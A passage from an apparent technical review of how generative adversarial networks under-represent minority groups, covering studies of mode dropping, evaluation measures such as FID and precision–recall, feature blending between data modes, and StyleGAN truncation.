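Dieng and colleagues also proposed a GAN that is rewarded for varied output, and it kept all ten digits throughout. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that an ordinary GAN can fit a ring of ten equal clusters perfectly with the right training settings, and that they chose settings to make it collapse.

Lee and colleagues made the minority group progressively smaller in three artificial datasets, including the red and green digits, and measured how much of each group the samples covered. Even where the minority did not vanish, the samples covered less of it than of the majority, and the gap widened as the minority shrank.

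Generators can favour one group even when neither is rarer in the training data. Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, inverted the colours of some handwritten digits to create a light group and a dark group. With equal groups, they trained ten generators and drew 1,000 images from each. Most of the generators favoured one group, but some favoured light digits and others dark ones. Sampling chance would rarely move the split by more than three percentage points, so most of this drift must have come from training. When one group made up 70% of the data, most generated images came from that group, whichever it was. A faithful generator would also do this, so the uneven runs are weaker evidence than the balanced ones about whether training itself favours a majority.

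They also tried a face generator, Progressive GAN (a predecessor of StyleGAN), on celebrity photographs, 61.4% of which show women. The samples were mostly of light-skinned women, and the few Black faces were worse in quality. They give no counts for the samples, so this test can't show amplification either.

A follow-up paper, *RepFair-GAN* (Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues, 2022), used photographs of house numbers. Half the training pictures were darkened, but 60% of the generated samples were dark. During training, the discriminator's gradients grew larger for the dark pictures than for the normal ones. Limiting the size of the gradients separately for each group made the split more even. In a similar test with digits, this method cut the difference between groups from about 18 points to 3. The imbalance returned when the limit was set too high to have an effect, which suggests that the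 gradients help cause it.

Kenfack and colleagues then trained on sets where one group made up 20%, 30% or 40% of the pictures, and the samples were heavily skewed towards the majority. But the majority in these tests was the darkened group, which the generator had already over-produced when the numbers were equal. The tests therefore can't show how much of the skew came from the group being more common and how much from its being darker. They also define bias as distance from an even split, so a generator that reproduced an 80/20 dataset exactly would count as biased.

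### Rare attributes in celebrity faces

In the most relevant experiment for faces, Yu, Li and colleagues (2020, *Inclusive GAN*) trained a stronger generator, StyleGAN2, on 30,000 photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity pictures with labels for 40 attributes. They left the data's own imbalance in place. For each of four groups that made up at most 6% of the photographs, they measured recall, the fraction of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated samples.

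| Group | Share of photographs | Recall for StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 2% | 0.461 |
| Narrow eyes and heavy makeup | 4% | 0.543 |
| Eyeglasses | 6% | 0.582 |
| Bags under the eyes, high cheekbones and "attractive" | 4% | 0.736 |

Recall over all the photographs was 0.730, but this figure uses many more images than the group figures, so it is safer to compare the groups with each other. The first three groups fit the expected pattern, with the rarest covered worst. The last group is as rare as the second, yet the generator covers it as well as it covers the whole dataset. Its faces combine features that are each fairly common in celebrity portraits, so a generator that has learned typical faces may need little extra to make them. A group's distance from the typical face may matter more than how rare its label is.

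Like Metz and colleagues, Yu and colleagues searched the generator's latent codes for the best match to each real photograph. They then averaged the error for each of the 40 attributes. The error tended to be higher for attributes that scored higher on an index of how rare the attribute was and how varied its photographs were (rank correlation 0.75). Because the index adds these two quantities together, the correlation does not show how much rarity contributes by itself.

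StyleGAN2 could have covered these groups better. Yu and colleagues added a second training objective that pulls at least one generated image towards each training photograph. Recall for bald faces rose from 0.461 to 0.666, and to 0.842 when they applied the new objective to bald faces only. The generator network was the same in each case, so it had the capacity to produce the missing faces. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the way ordinary GANs match images, in which each generated image moves towards some real images but nothing ensures that every photograph is matched.

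Low recall does not imply a low attribute share. Bald faces could make up 2% of the samples but all resemble a few men, which is intra-mode collapse. With a class-conditional GAN, which takes a class label as an extra input, a user can fix the shares by requesting as many images of a rare class as of a common one, but the images can still lack variety. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports collapse confined to the rare classes in two such GANs trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes. A class collapsed as the generator's weights for that class suddenly grew, and penalizing that growth reduced the collapse. The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) also warns that conditioning on a label only partly solves the problem.

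### How a StyleGAN3 discriminator scores real faces

If training favours common kinds of face, the discriminator might score them higher. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran the discriminator from Nvidia's public StyleGAN3 face model on the photographs in FFHQ, its training set. They asked 300 people to label the perceived race of faces from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring pictures. Nearly three quarters of the labels in the top group were white and none were Black, while Black was the most common label in the bottom group. Across the whole set, scores rose steadily with brighter pictures and lighter skin.

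They also collected 1,043 pictures of men and women from Google Image Search, with labels for perceived race (Asian, Black or white) and hair length. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered the scores of men in all three groups, and long-haired Black men scored lowest of all. Among women, the differences were small, except that Black women with long hair scored lower than those with short hair.

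Grissom and colleagues conclude that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator. In theory, though, an ideal discriminator's bias reflects the generator's errors. Its score depends on the ratio of p to q, so a low score for a real photograph means that the generator makes too many such pictures, and a high score means it makes too few. Lee and colleagues use the score this way to find training images that the generator rarely produces. On this reading, the discriminator would be pushing the generator towards light-skinned faces because they were under-represented in the samples. Grissom and colleagues also found that pink hair is rare in FFHQ but common among the top-scoring pictures, which they call pathological. The theory would explain this result if the generator seldom produced pink hair.

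Neither interpretation is secure, because the scores don't behave like those of an ideal discriminator. StyleGAN's discriminator returns a raw number that should equal log(p/q), and many of the reported scores lie between 50 and 200. A score of 50 would mean that a picture is more than 10^21 times as common among the photographs as among the samples. Either this discriminator is extremely far from its optimum, or the scores are on a different scale from the one used in training. The scores of the pictures from Google are even harder to interpret, because the theory assigns no particular score to images that come from neither the training set nor the generator.

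The study also covers only one trained model. It does not count how many faces the generator makes from each group, so it does not show whether the low-scoring groups are too rare or too common among the samples.

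## How can one tell what a generator leaves out?

Researchers have to infer what a GAN leaves out by comparing its samples with the training photographs. Some other generative models can compute the probability of any given image, so a researcher could check whether a photograph of a bald man gets too low a probability. A GAN only produces samples, which is why Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, classes it as an implicit model. Borji reviewed more than 24 numerical measures for evaluating generators and found no consensus on which is best. Choosing one is difficult partly because generators fail in different ways. A measure that detects a missing group may not detect that a group has half its proper share, or that all its members look alike.

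### Counting near-duplicates

In a group of 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. More generally, if N outcomes are equally likely, a repeat becomes likely after about √N draws. Arora and Zhang used this in reverse to estimate how many distinct images a generator can make. A program draws a batch of s samples and picks out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks whether any pair shows the same picture. If about half of all batches contain a duplicate, the generator makes roughly s² distinct images. (The chance of a repeat is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), so the exact figure would be 0.72 s².)

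Arora and Zhang applied this test to GANs trained on CelebA's 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, an early convolutional design, a batch of about 400 faces was enough to find duplicates, which implies some 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. ALI, which also trains a network to turn images back into latent codes, needed a batch of about 1,000, which implies a million. The duplicates were not copies of training photographs, so memorisation doesn't explain them. Arora and Zhang think even a million is low for human faces. Most people know several thousand others and find no doubles among them except twins, which by the same arithmetic puts the number of distinct faces well into the millions. They also used the test to find that variety grows with the size of the discriminator, as described earlier.

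Comparing a generator's estimated variety with the size of its training set can mislead. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (Izutov, 2018) reported a generator whose estimated variety was three times the size of its training set. But that set had only 20,000 photographs, so the estimate was 60,000 faces, well below the estimate for DCGAN.

The arithmetic assumes that all the images are equally likely. If a generator made one particular face 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, about 60% of batches of 20 would contain that face at least twice. The test would then give an estimate of at most 400 distinct images, even if the generator could make billions. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure, which is fair, but the estimate doesn't show which kinds of image are affected. If a generator had only ten minority faces, which together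 made up 4% of its samples, and never repeated any other face, about half of all batches of 100 would contain a duplicate, suggesting some 10,000 images in total. If it made no minority faces at all, it would never repeat itself and would pass the test.

Testing for duplicates within one group at a time is more informative. For a GAN trained on the labelled classes of CIFAR-10, duplicates appeared in batches of 50 generated cars, but finding them among aeroplanes took batches of 500. From these batch sizes, the GAN is estimated to produce 2,500 distinct cars and 250,000 distinct aeroplanes.

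### Fréchet inception distance

The most common measure of a GAN's output is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A program passes the photographs and the samples through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort the ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and records 2,048 numbers, called features, for each image. It then summarises each set of features by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which describes how the features spread and vary together. With r for the real photographs and g for the generated samples,

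FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. It reaches zero when the means and covariances match, even if the two sets differ in other ways.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the data, and its mean on that feature is one standard deviation from everyone else's, with the same spread. Leaving the group out gives an FID of 0.002, against 0.26 for leaving out a similar group that makes up half the data. The ratio is about 130, whereas for the Jensen–Shannon divergence it was about 15. If the generator produces the 4% group at half its real share, FID is only 0.0005. Unless a small group looks very different from the rest, leaving it out will hardly change FID.

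The features are also a poor fit for faces, because ImageNet has no category for people. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, traced which parts of StyleGAN2's faces most affected FID. These were mostly outside the face, on things that ImageNet has categories for, such as seat belts and bow ties. When they selected samples so that Inception-v3 assigned them to ImageNet categories in the same proportions as the FFHQ photographs, FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70. With features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the same selection lowered the distance by less than 1%. So FID responds to proportions, but the proportion of seat belts may affect it more than the proportion of any age group.

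Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored real ImageNet photographs as if a generator had made them. A random 10,000 of them, less than 1% of the training set, had an FID of 4.13, and 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. Most researchers would take either score as a sign of a very good generator, so a GAN that only repeated a few tens of thousands of pictures could score well. But these random subsets kept each kind of image in roughly its proper share, so the experiment doesn't test whether FID would miss a dropped group. It does show that FID depends on the number of images, and scores are therefore comparable only at equal sample sizes.

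FID is a better guide to realism than to what a generator leaves out. In *Beyond FID* (2026), Nierula, Melnik and colleagues showed 20 participants GAN-generated faces from successive stages of training. The participants accepted more faces as real when the FID was lower. The exceptions often involved badly drawn glasses or odd skin texture.

### Precision and recall

Because FID combines realism and variety in one number, a bad score doesn't show which is lacking. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed scoring the two separately. Most recall figures in GAN papers on faces use the version that Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues developed in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). They convert 50,000 photographs and 50,000 samples into features. Around each sample they draw a ball that just reaches its third-nearest neighbour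 among the other samples, and the balls together approximate the range of images the generator can make. Recall is the fraction of photographs that fall inside this range. Precision is the fraction of samples that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the photographs.

Two settings of a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ show why measuring precision and recall helps. One gave good faces with limited variety, and the other gave varied faces that were nearly all distorted. Their FIDs were almost equal, but the first had much higher precision and the second higher recall. BigGAN, which generates ImageNet pictures, had quite good FID for lemons and broccoli although its recall was very low. These classes vary little, so missing much of their variety worsens FID only slightly.

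Recall can also miss skewed proportions. A photograph counts as covered if it falls inside even one ball, however few samples are nearby. If a generator makes 200 minority faces where it should make 400, those samples lie further apart, so their balls are larger and can still cover most of the minority photographs. The balls also cover empty space. Vashist and colleagues drew two pentagons of points with no point in common, and precision and recall were both a perfect 1.

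### Trying the measures on known gaps

Researchers can test a measure on data from which they have deliberately removed something. Liu (2023), in *A Systematic Study on Quantifying Bias in GAN-Augmented Data*, removed classes one at a time from the handwritten digits and from CIFAR-10, and scored what was left with five measures. Scores worsened steadily as classes disappeared for FID and for two measures that sort images into clusters and compare the share in each, but on CIFAR-10 these three detected nothing until at least six of the ten classes were gone. The Inception score, which rewards samples that a classifier labels confidently and spreads over many labels, worked on CIFAR-10, but on the digits it did not detect the loss until only one class was left. The fifth measure, a variant of the Inception score, was inconsistent on both datasets.

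The measures also gave conflicting results for a real generator. Liu trained a DCGAN on the digits and rescaled every measure to run from 0 (most diverse) to 1 (least diverse), and the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. Liu concluded that no single measure reliably quantifies exaggerated bias across different kinds of image. The experiments removed whole classes, which should be easier to detect than a drop in a class's share, so these measures are probably worse at detecting amplification than the results suggest.

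Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested the recall score and five later measures of diversity on artificial data. In one test, the real data had ten clusters and the samples gradually lost nine of them. Recall behaved correctly when the clusters vanished one after another, but not when all nine shrank together, as they would under amplification. All six measures failed a test in which the samples formed one broad cluster spanning two real ones. Räisä and colleagues advise using such measures only to compare generators, because none can establish that a generator is good in absolute terms.

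Another family of measures compares two sets of images by the average similarity between pairs. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) reports that these measures detected intra-mode collapse in all 20 trials. When the experimenters dropped a mode whose absence left the average features unchanged, the measures detected the loss with Inception features in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 1 in 20 when nothing was wrong. Recall changed by no more than 0.05, so it did not reveal the missing mode either. The experimenters chose a mode whose absence would be hard to detect, so this is close to a worst case, but the loss of a minority that differs from the majority in several opposite ways could be almost as hard to detect.

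*CADMA* accounts for proportions by pairing photographs with nearby samples, using each sample only once, and measuring the share of photographs that are paired. With 10,000 of each, a generator that makes 200 minority faces instead of 400 leaves about 200 photographs unpaired, so the score falls by 0.02. On the seven clusters described earlier, the score differed from the true value by 0.02 on average, and ordinary recall by 0.21. The paper calls the unpaired photographs "mode dropping", but its separate score for them covers only photographs with some samples nearby, so that score falls back towards zero once a group vanishes completely. The pairing also relies on features from a pretrained network. If that network places minority and majority faces close together, surplus majority faces will be paired with the minority photographs and the score won't fall.

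### Looking for missing objects

None of these scores shows what is missing. To find out, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared the contents of 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated scenes. They used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as one of 336 kinds of object, to measure the area that each kind covered in the two sets. To check for sampling noise, they also compared two random sets of real photographs, which differed only slightly.

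A Progressive GAN trained on pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, Bau and colleagues measured the mismatch between generated and real images by applying the FID formula to the areas that objects covered. The result was 428.4 for WGAN-GP (an older design), 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

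They then asked what the generators put in place of the missing objects. For a photograph that contained a person, they searched for the closest picture that the later layers of the generator could make. The whole generator can't draw anything that those layers can't, because all its images pass through them. In the closest picture, the person was usually absent rather than distorted, as if the scene had never contained one. Looking for flaws in samples would therefore not reveal this kind of omission.

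The method finds only what the segmentation network can label. It would show that a face generator makes too few hats, but pixel labels such as "person" don't distinguish age or perceived race. Area also differs from frequency, because the area labeled "person" shrinks both when people are smaller and when there are fewer of them.

### Counting attributes

For faces, the direct approach is to have annotators or a classifier label the generated samples, then compare how common each attribute is in the samples and in the training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of diffusion models, measures bias by a simple attribute share and notes that more elaborate measures have not been widely adopted because they are harder to interpret or compute.

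A classifier's mistakes do not cancel out when the attribute is rare. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the samples, and a classifier finds 84% of its members but also assigns 3% of everyone else to it. The share it reports is

0.04 × 0.84 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.034 + 0.029 = 0.062

or 6.2%. Nearly half the faces it counts belong to someone else. The error also blurs any change in the share:

| True share of the group | Share the classifier reports |
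|---|---|
| 4% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 4.6% |
| 0% | 3.0% |

Suppose a group makes up 4% of the training set according to its labels, and a generator halves that share to 2%. A researcher who ran this classifier on the generated images would get 4.6% and conclude that the group had grown slightly. Running the classifier on the training photographs as well would reveal the drop, but it would appear to be a quarter instead of a half.

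Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, measured such errors on real output. They paid workers to label about 9,000 faces from a public StyleGAN2 model and compared the labels with automatic counts. A gender classifier that was right about 97% of the time still misjudged the share of women by 5% of its true value. For other classifiers, attributes and generators, the error reached 17%. Some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements of less than 3%, smaller than these errors. Teo and colleagues correct the count by solving the formula above for the true share. In the example, (0.062 − 0.03)/(0.84 − 0.03) gives the true 4%. The correction cut the gender classifier's error to 0.6%. It needs error rates that hold for generated faces, but researchers usually measure them on photographs.

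Classifiers can also exaggerate changes in attributes that vary by degree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, ran one classifier on both CelebA photographs and the output of a diffusion model. The average difference in the share of faces with an attribute was as little as 0.7 percentage points for attributes that faces either clearly have or clearly lack, but at least 3.25 points for attributes on a spectrum. A classifier has to divide a spectrum at some threshold, and if many faces lie near it, a slight change in all of them moves many across. A generator that made every face a little lighter could therefore appear to have lost many dark-skinned people. For traits such as face shape, measuring the faces directly avoids the need for a threshold.

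Even a perfect classifier needs enough samples. If a group makes up 4% of a generator's output, its measured share will usually fall between 2.8% and 5.2% in a sample of 1,000 faces, and between 3.6% and 4.4% in a sample of 10,000. A study of a few hundred faces can't reliably distinguish a faithful generator from one that has halved a small group's share.

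## In what sense does a GAN average faces?

A GAN's generator averages in the sense that it blends features, such as the number or colour of objects, and it can produce images that fall between two kinds in the training data. Averaging the pixels of training photographs does not explain why GAN faces look alike, because adversarial training penalises it.

### Averaging pixels

Pixel averaging comes from a different kind of training, in which a network predicts a picture and its loss is the squared difference between each pixel it outputs and the true one. When several pictures are plausible, the output with the lowest average loss is their mean.

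Suppose two photographs of the same man are equally common in the data and identical except that he wears dark-framed glasses in one. At a pixel on the frame, the brightness is 20 with glasses and 200 without. If a network outputs 20, its squared error is zero half the time and 180², or 32,400, the other half, which averages 16,200. Outputting 200 gives the same average. Outputting 110 is off by 90 every time, for a squared error of 8,100. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore draws faint grey frames, which appear in neither photograph.

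A GAN's objective ranks the options in the opposite order. The ghost image never occurs in the data, so the optimal discriminator scores it 0.

| What the generator produces | Average squared error at the pixel | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ghost image | 8,100 | 0.693 (the maximum) |
| Always the same one of the two photographs | 16,200 | 0.216 |
| Each photograph half the time | 16,200 | 0 |

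The second row is mode dropping, which the GAN objective prefers to blur.

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun made this argument about video in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015). If a clip can continue in two equally likely ways, squared error favours the average of the two continuations, which a discriminator can easily reject. They trained networks to predict the next frame of a clip, and adding a discriminator gave sharper frames that were also closer to the true ones. However, they had trained the adversarial network further on larger patches, so the discriminator may not account for all of the improvement. *Deep Frame Interpolation* (2017) fits the table better. Its adversarial training produced frames that looked more natural than those from training on squared error, but had a slightly higher squared error.

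A discriminator can also easily learn to detect blur. *Generative adversarial interpolative autoencoding* (2018) points out that real pictures contain sharp edges, so a discriminator can recognise generated pictures by their smoothed edges.

Composite photographs average pixels. Francis Galton made them in the 1880s by exposing several portraits on one plate, aligned at the eyes. A network trained with squared error to output one fixed picture for all of FFHQ would produce much the same thing, the pixel mean of 70,000 aligned faces. Features that line up would remain visible, but hair and backgrounds would blur. A GAN face has distinct hairs and a particular background. Even the face that StyleGAN generates from its average latent code, the point towards which truncation pulls samples, is sharp, because StyleGAN averages codes rather than pictures.

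A sharp picture can still show a person with middling features, though. The discriminator's dislike of blur does nothing to prevent that.

### Blending features

The best evidence that generators blend features comes from pictures much simpler than faces. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) built training sets in which they controlled a feature exactly, then measured it in the generated images. Each set had between 100,000 and a million images, so the generator had plenty of examples. They mainly used WGAN-GP because the older DCGAN missed too many modes.

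Every picture in one training set contained exactly six dots, in random colours and places. The generated pictures contained from four to nine dots, with counts that centred on six but leaned slightly high. Rendered scenes with a fixed number of solid objects gave a similar pattern. This is the opposite of mode collapse, because the generator varied something that never varied in the training data.

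Another set consisted of discs divided into coloured slices like pie charts. When every training disc was 30% red, the red share in the samples formed a bell curve around 30%. When Zhao and colleagues trained on discs that were either 30% or 90% red, the samples formed two separate groups. With discs that were either 30% or 40% red, the most common value in the samples was 35%, which no training disc had.

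Some of that could be imprecision. Two equal bell curves centred on 30% and 40% add up to a single hump with its peak at 35% whenever each has a standard deviation of at least 5 percentage points. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues predicted how the samples would be distributed if the generator learned each value separately and mixed the results. The prediction was accurate for 30% and 90%. For 30% and 40%, the samples clustered around 35% more tightly than predicted, so two similar values in the data do seem to pull samples towards the middle.

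They call this prototype enhancement, after a finding in psychology. People who have seen a set of similar examples are more likely to recognise the average, which they have never seen, than the examples themselves.

Zhao and colleagues found the same patterns with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which have no discriminator and learn by compressing images into short codes and reconstructing them. Adversarial training is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Changing the network design also made little difference. They do not identify the common cause.

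This blending would not necessarily make faces more average. The middle of the 30% and 40% discs is 35% before and after blending, and every training disc was already 5 points away from it. The samples could therefore peak at 35% and still be as spread out as the training data. In the single-value experiments, they were more spread out than the training data. Prototype enhancement predicts that a generator will fill in the space between similar faces, but whether its faces end up closer to the mean face has to be measured.

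Zhao and colleagues also studied one feature while letting the others take between 1 and 50 values. The distribution of the studied feature widened only slightly as the others varied more, but some values that had stayed apart began to merge. Faces vary in far more ways than discs, so merging may be more common with faces.

Generators also produce combinations of features that are absent from their training data. In one experiment, discs varied in size, position and the proportion colored red, giving about 2,000 possible combinations. When the training set contained 10 or 20 of them, the generator reproduced those almost exactly. With about 100, it produced a substantial number of new ones while still covering nearly all the old ones. Networks with 3 million and 24 million weights behaved almost identically.

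In a related test with rendered scenes, one pairing of shapes appeared in training with only about a quarter of the possible colour pairings. With 16 possible combinations of features, the generator rarely gave those shapes a new colour pairing. With 81, it gave them all the colour pairings about equally often. But the shapes themselves appeared roughly as often as they had in training. By analogy, a face generator might start drawing bald women after seeing only bald men, without changing the share of bald people. On this evidence, mixing features doesn't amplify an imbalance in any single attribute.

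### Images in the gap

Blending also has a geometric cause when the data fall into separate kinds with nothing in between. A generator is a continuous function, so a small change in the latent code makes a small change in the image. The codes are drawn from a single connected region, usually with a Gaussian distribution. A continuous function keeps a connected region connected, so the generator's images also form one connected set.

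*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) illustrates this with data that take only two values, −2 and +2, equally often. The code z is a random number between −1 and 1. A generator that produces both values must also produce everything between them. If its output changes by at most L for each unit of z, crossing the gap of 4 takes an interval of z at least 4/L long. The full range of z has length 2, so at least 2/L of the samples fall in the gap. That is 10% for L = 20 and 1% for L = 200. The share never reaches zero unless the generator produces only one of the two values.

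So the generator has to trade off in-between images against dropped modes. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on a mixture of 20,000 celebrity faces and 20,000 bedrooms. It generated faces, bedrooms, and images that were partly both. They then replaced the generator with five smaller ones, with the frequency of each learned during training. This version learned to keep the two kinds of image apart.

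Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a general limit. Suppose the data consist of two equally common kinds, at least a distance d apart. The codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution in any number of dimensions, and the generator's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between codes. Let α be the precision, meaning here the fraction of samples that belong to either kind, and suppose the generator produces both kinds equally often. The proof goes as follows:

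1. The codes that produce the first kind have total probability α/2, and so do the codes that produce the second.
2. A code for the first kind and a code for the second must be at least d/L apart, because the images are at least d apart.
3. Widen each of the two regions of codes by d/(2L) in every direction. They still don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.
4. A known result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives the least probability that widening can add. The region that gains least is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, each widened region has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/2) + d/(2L)).
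5. Twice that quantity can't exceed 1, which gives α ≤ 2Φ(−d/(2L)).

| Gap divided by steepness, d/L | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 32% |

The limit holds for any training method and any discriminator. It gets stricter when the data contain more kinds, since each kind needs its own borders. When Tanielian and colleagues trained a GAN on nine clusters of points, its precision levelled off at about 80% as training continued.

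They also looked for in-between images with real data by finding the codes around which the generator's output changes fastest. On handwritten digits, these codes gave ambiguous figures that resembled both a 0 and a 6. On pictures of clothing, they gave shoes with impossible shapes. Discarding the 20% of digit samples with the fastest change raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% and lowered recall from 93.7% to 91.8%. So most of the discarded digits were acceptable, and discarding them reduced variety somewhat.

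A steeper generator would waste fewer samples, but steepness makes training unstable. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) calculated the minimum steepness a generator needs to match two bell-shaped clusters exactly. It grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the clusters. For equal clusters with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 7 when the centres are 4 apart and about 90 when they are 6 apart. In their experiment with centres 20 apart, a VAE filled the gap with samples, while a GAN left it empty but lost parts of the clusters. When they capped the GAN's steepness at 1, it put nearly all its samples on one cluster. They note that several leading GANs, including StyleGAN2, restrain the generator's steepness to keep training stable.

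### What a gap would do to a small group

A generator can also reduce the waste by producing fewer faces from a small group, which skews the mix of faces. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the data and is separated from the rest by a gap, with d/L = 0.1. To keep the group in proportion, the generator has to put about 0.9% of its samples in the gap, nearly a quarter as many as it puts in the group. If it gives the group fewer codes, the border moves out to where the Gaussian has lower density, and fewer samples fall in the gap.

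Such a generator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence when about 3.1% of its samples belong to the group and 0.8% are in-between images. With d/L = 0.35, the group's share at the minimum is only 1.3%. Amplification could therefore occur even with a perfect discriminator and perfect training, as long as the gap is real and the generator's steepness is limited.

### Do faces have gaps?

None of these results shows that face photographs fall into separate kinds. Khayatkhoei and colleagues say they assumed that real data has gaps and did not verify it. A young face can change gradually into an old one, or a light-skinned face into a dark-skinned one, with a plausible person at every step, whereas a bedroom can't change into a face this way. A generator that bridges two such groups of faces produces plausible people in between, so the bridge doesn't lower precision or give training a reason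 to shrink either group.

Salmona and colleagues suggest that GANs may do well on celebrity faces because those data have no well-separated modes. Good samples are weak evidence for this, since a GAN that missed every face on the far side of a gap would also generate good ones. A more helpful result comes from Yu and colleagues, who greatly improved coverage of bald people without changing StyleGAN2's network. The generator's continuity therefore can't explain most of what was missing.

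*Mode Collapse and Regularity of Optimal Transportation Maps* (Lei, Guo and colleagues, 2019) argues that the optimal transport map, which moves the random codes onto the data with the smallest average squared distance, can have jumps even when the data form one connected region. This can happen if the region isn't convex (for example, if it is shaped like a crescent). The paper's test on celebrity faces supported the presence of such jumps. But a GAN doesn't have to learn the optimal map. It can bend a cloud of codes into a crescent without tearing it, so a jump in the optimal map doesn't force the generator to drop any of the data.

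Some facial differences seem to have fewer plausible intermediate cases than others. A person either wears glasses or doesn't, and half a pair of glasses would not look plausible in a photograph. Some of the GAN faces that Nierula and colleagues showed to their participants had flawed glasses, although a generator can also draw glasses badly for other reasons.

Pose is a less obvious case. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) blended pairs of FFHQ faces by moving in a straight line between their codes in an autoencoder. Every step gave a plausible face when the two faces had the same pose and layout, but the faces halfway along looked implausible when the pose and layout differed. A head can turn gradually from one pose to the other, so the data has no gap between them. The straight line missed the intermediate poses, but a GAN can learn a curved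 path that follows them.

Diffusion models can blend too. In the experiment by Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model kept the two distant clusters apart. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, used the same spacing relative to cluster width but drew 100 million samples, some of which fell between neighbouring clusters. Moving one cluster further away or training on more data made such samples much rarer. Aithal and colleagues attribute the blending to the network's smooth approximation of a function that should jump between clusters. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds more in-between samples when the learned function is smoother. Aithal and colleagues trained another model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it generated some hands with extra or missing fingers.

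Counts of fingers or dots must be whole numbers, so blending between them produces an obvious mistake. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) stresses that blending can be useful when it produces a plausible combination that the training data lacked. When a face generator blends two ages or two skin tones, it usually produces a believable person, so any effect on the mix of faces would show up only in counts or measurements.

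## What does truncation do to variety and to rare attributes?

Truncation keeps latent codes close to their average during sampling, which gives cleaner pictures but less variety. It doesn't change the generator's weights, so a single trained StyleGAN model can produce quite different sets of faces depending on how strongly someone truncates the codes.

### Two forms of truncation

BigGAN, the ImageNet generator, truncates the input code z. During training, each number in z comes from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To draw samples, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, redraw any number whose magnitude exceeds a chosen limit until it falls within it. A limit of 2 affects about one number in 22, and a limit of 0.5 affects more than half.

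StyleGAN truncates the intermediate code w instead, by moving it towards the average:

w' = w_avg + psi · (w − w_avg)

The average latent code, w_avg, is the mean of w over many random codes z. The truncation level, psi, is the fraction of each code's distance from w_avg that remains after truncation. At psi = 1 nothing changes, and at psi = 0.7 every code keeps 70% of its distance. BigGAN's rule doesn't change moderate values, while StyleGAN's rule moves every code toward the average when psi is below 1.

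At psi = 0 all codes become the average code, so the generator makes the same face every time, apart from random details such as the placement of hairs. For FFHQ, Karras and colleagues describe it as a sort of average face, and it looked similar in every network they trained. As they lowered psi, other faces changed smoothly into this one. When they made psi negative, which moves a code to the opposite side of the average, the viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and gender often flipped. Many attributes therefore seem to lie roughly along lines through the average code, with opposite values on either side.

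### Why codes near the average give cleaner images

Karras and colleagues point out that the training data contain few examples of unusual images, so the generator is likely to learn them badly. Truncation avoids the codes that produce these images by staying near the average. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) supports this. It scores each code by how densely other codes surround it, and the samples with the highest scores had high precision and low recall.

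The shape of the latent space also helps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues took a million StyleGAN codes that gave realistic images and joined them in pairs with straight lines. Only 2.4% of the lines passed far into codes that gave unrealistic images. The average code is a blend of many codes, so it should lie well inside the realistic region.

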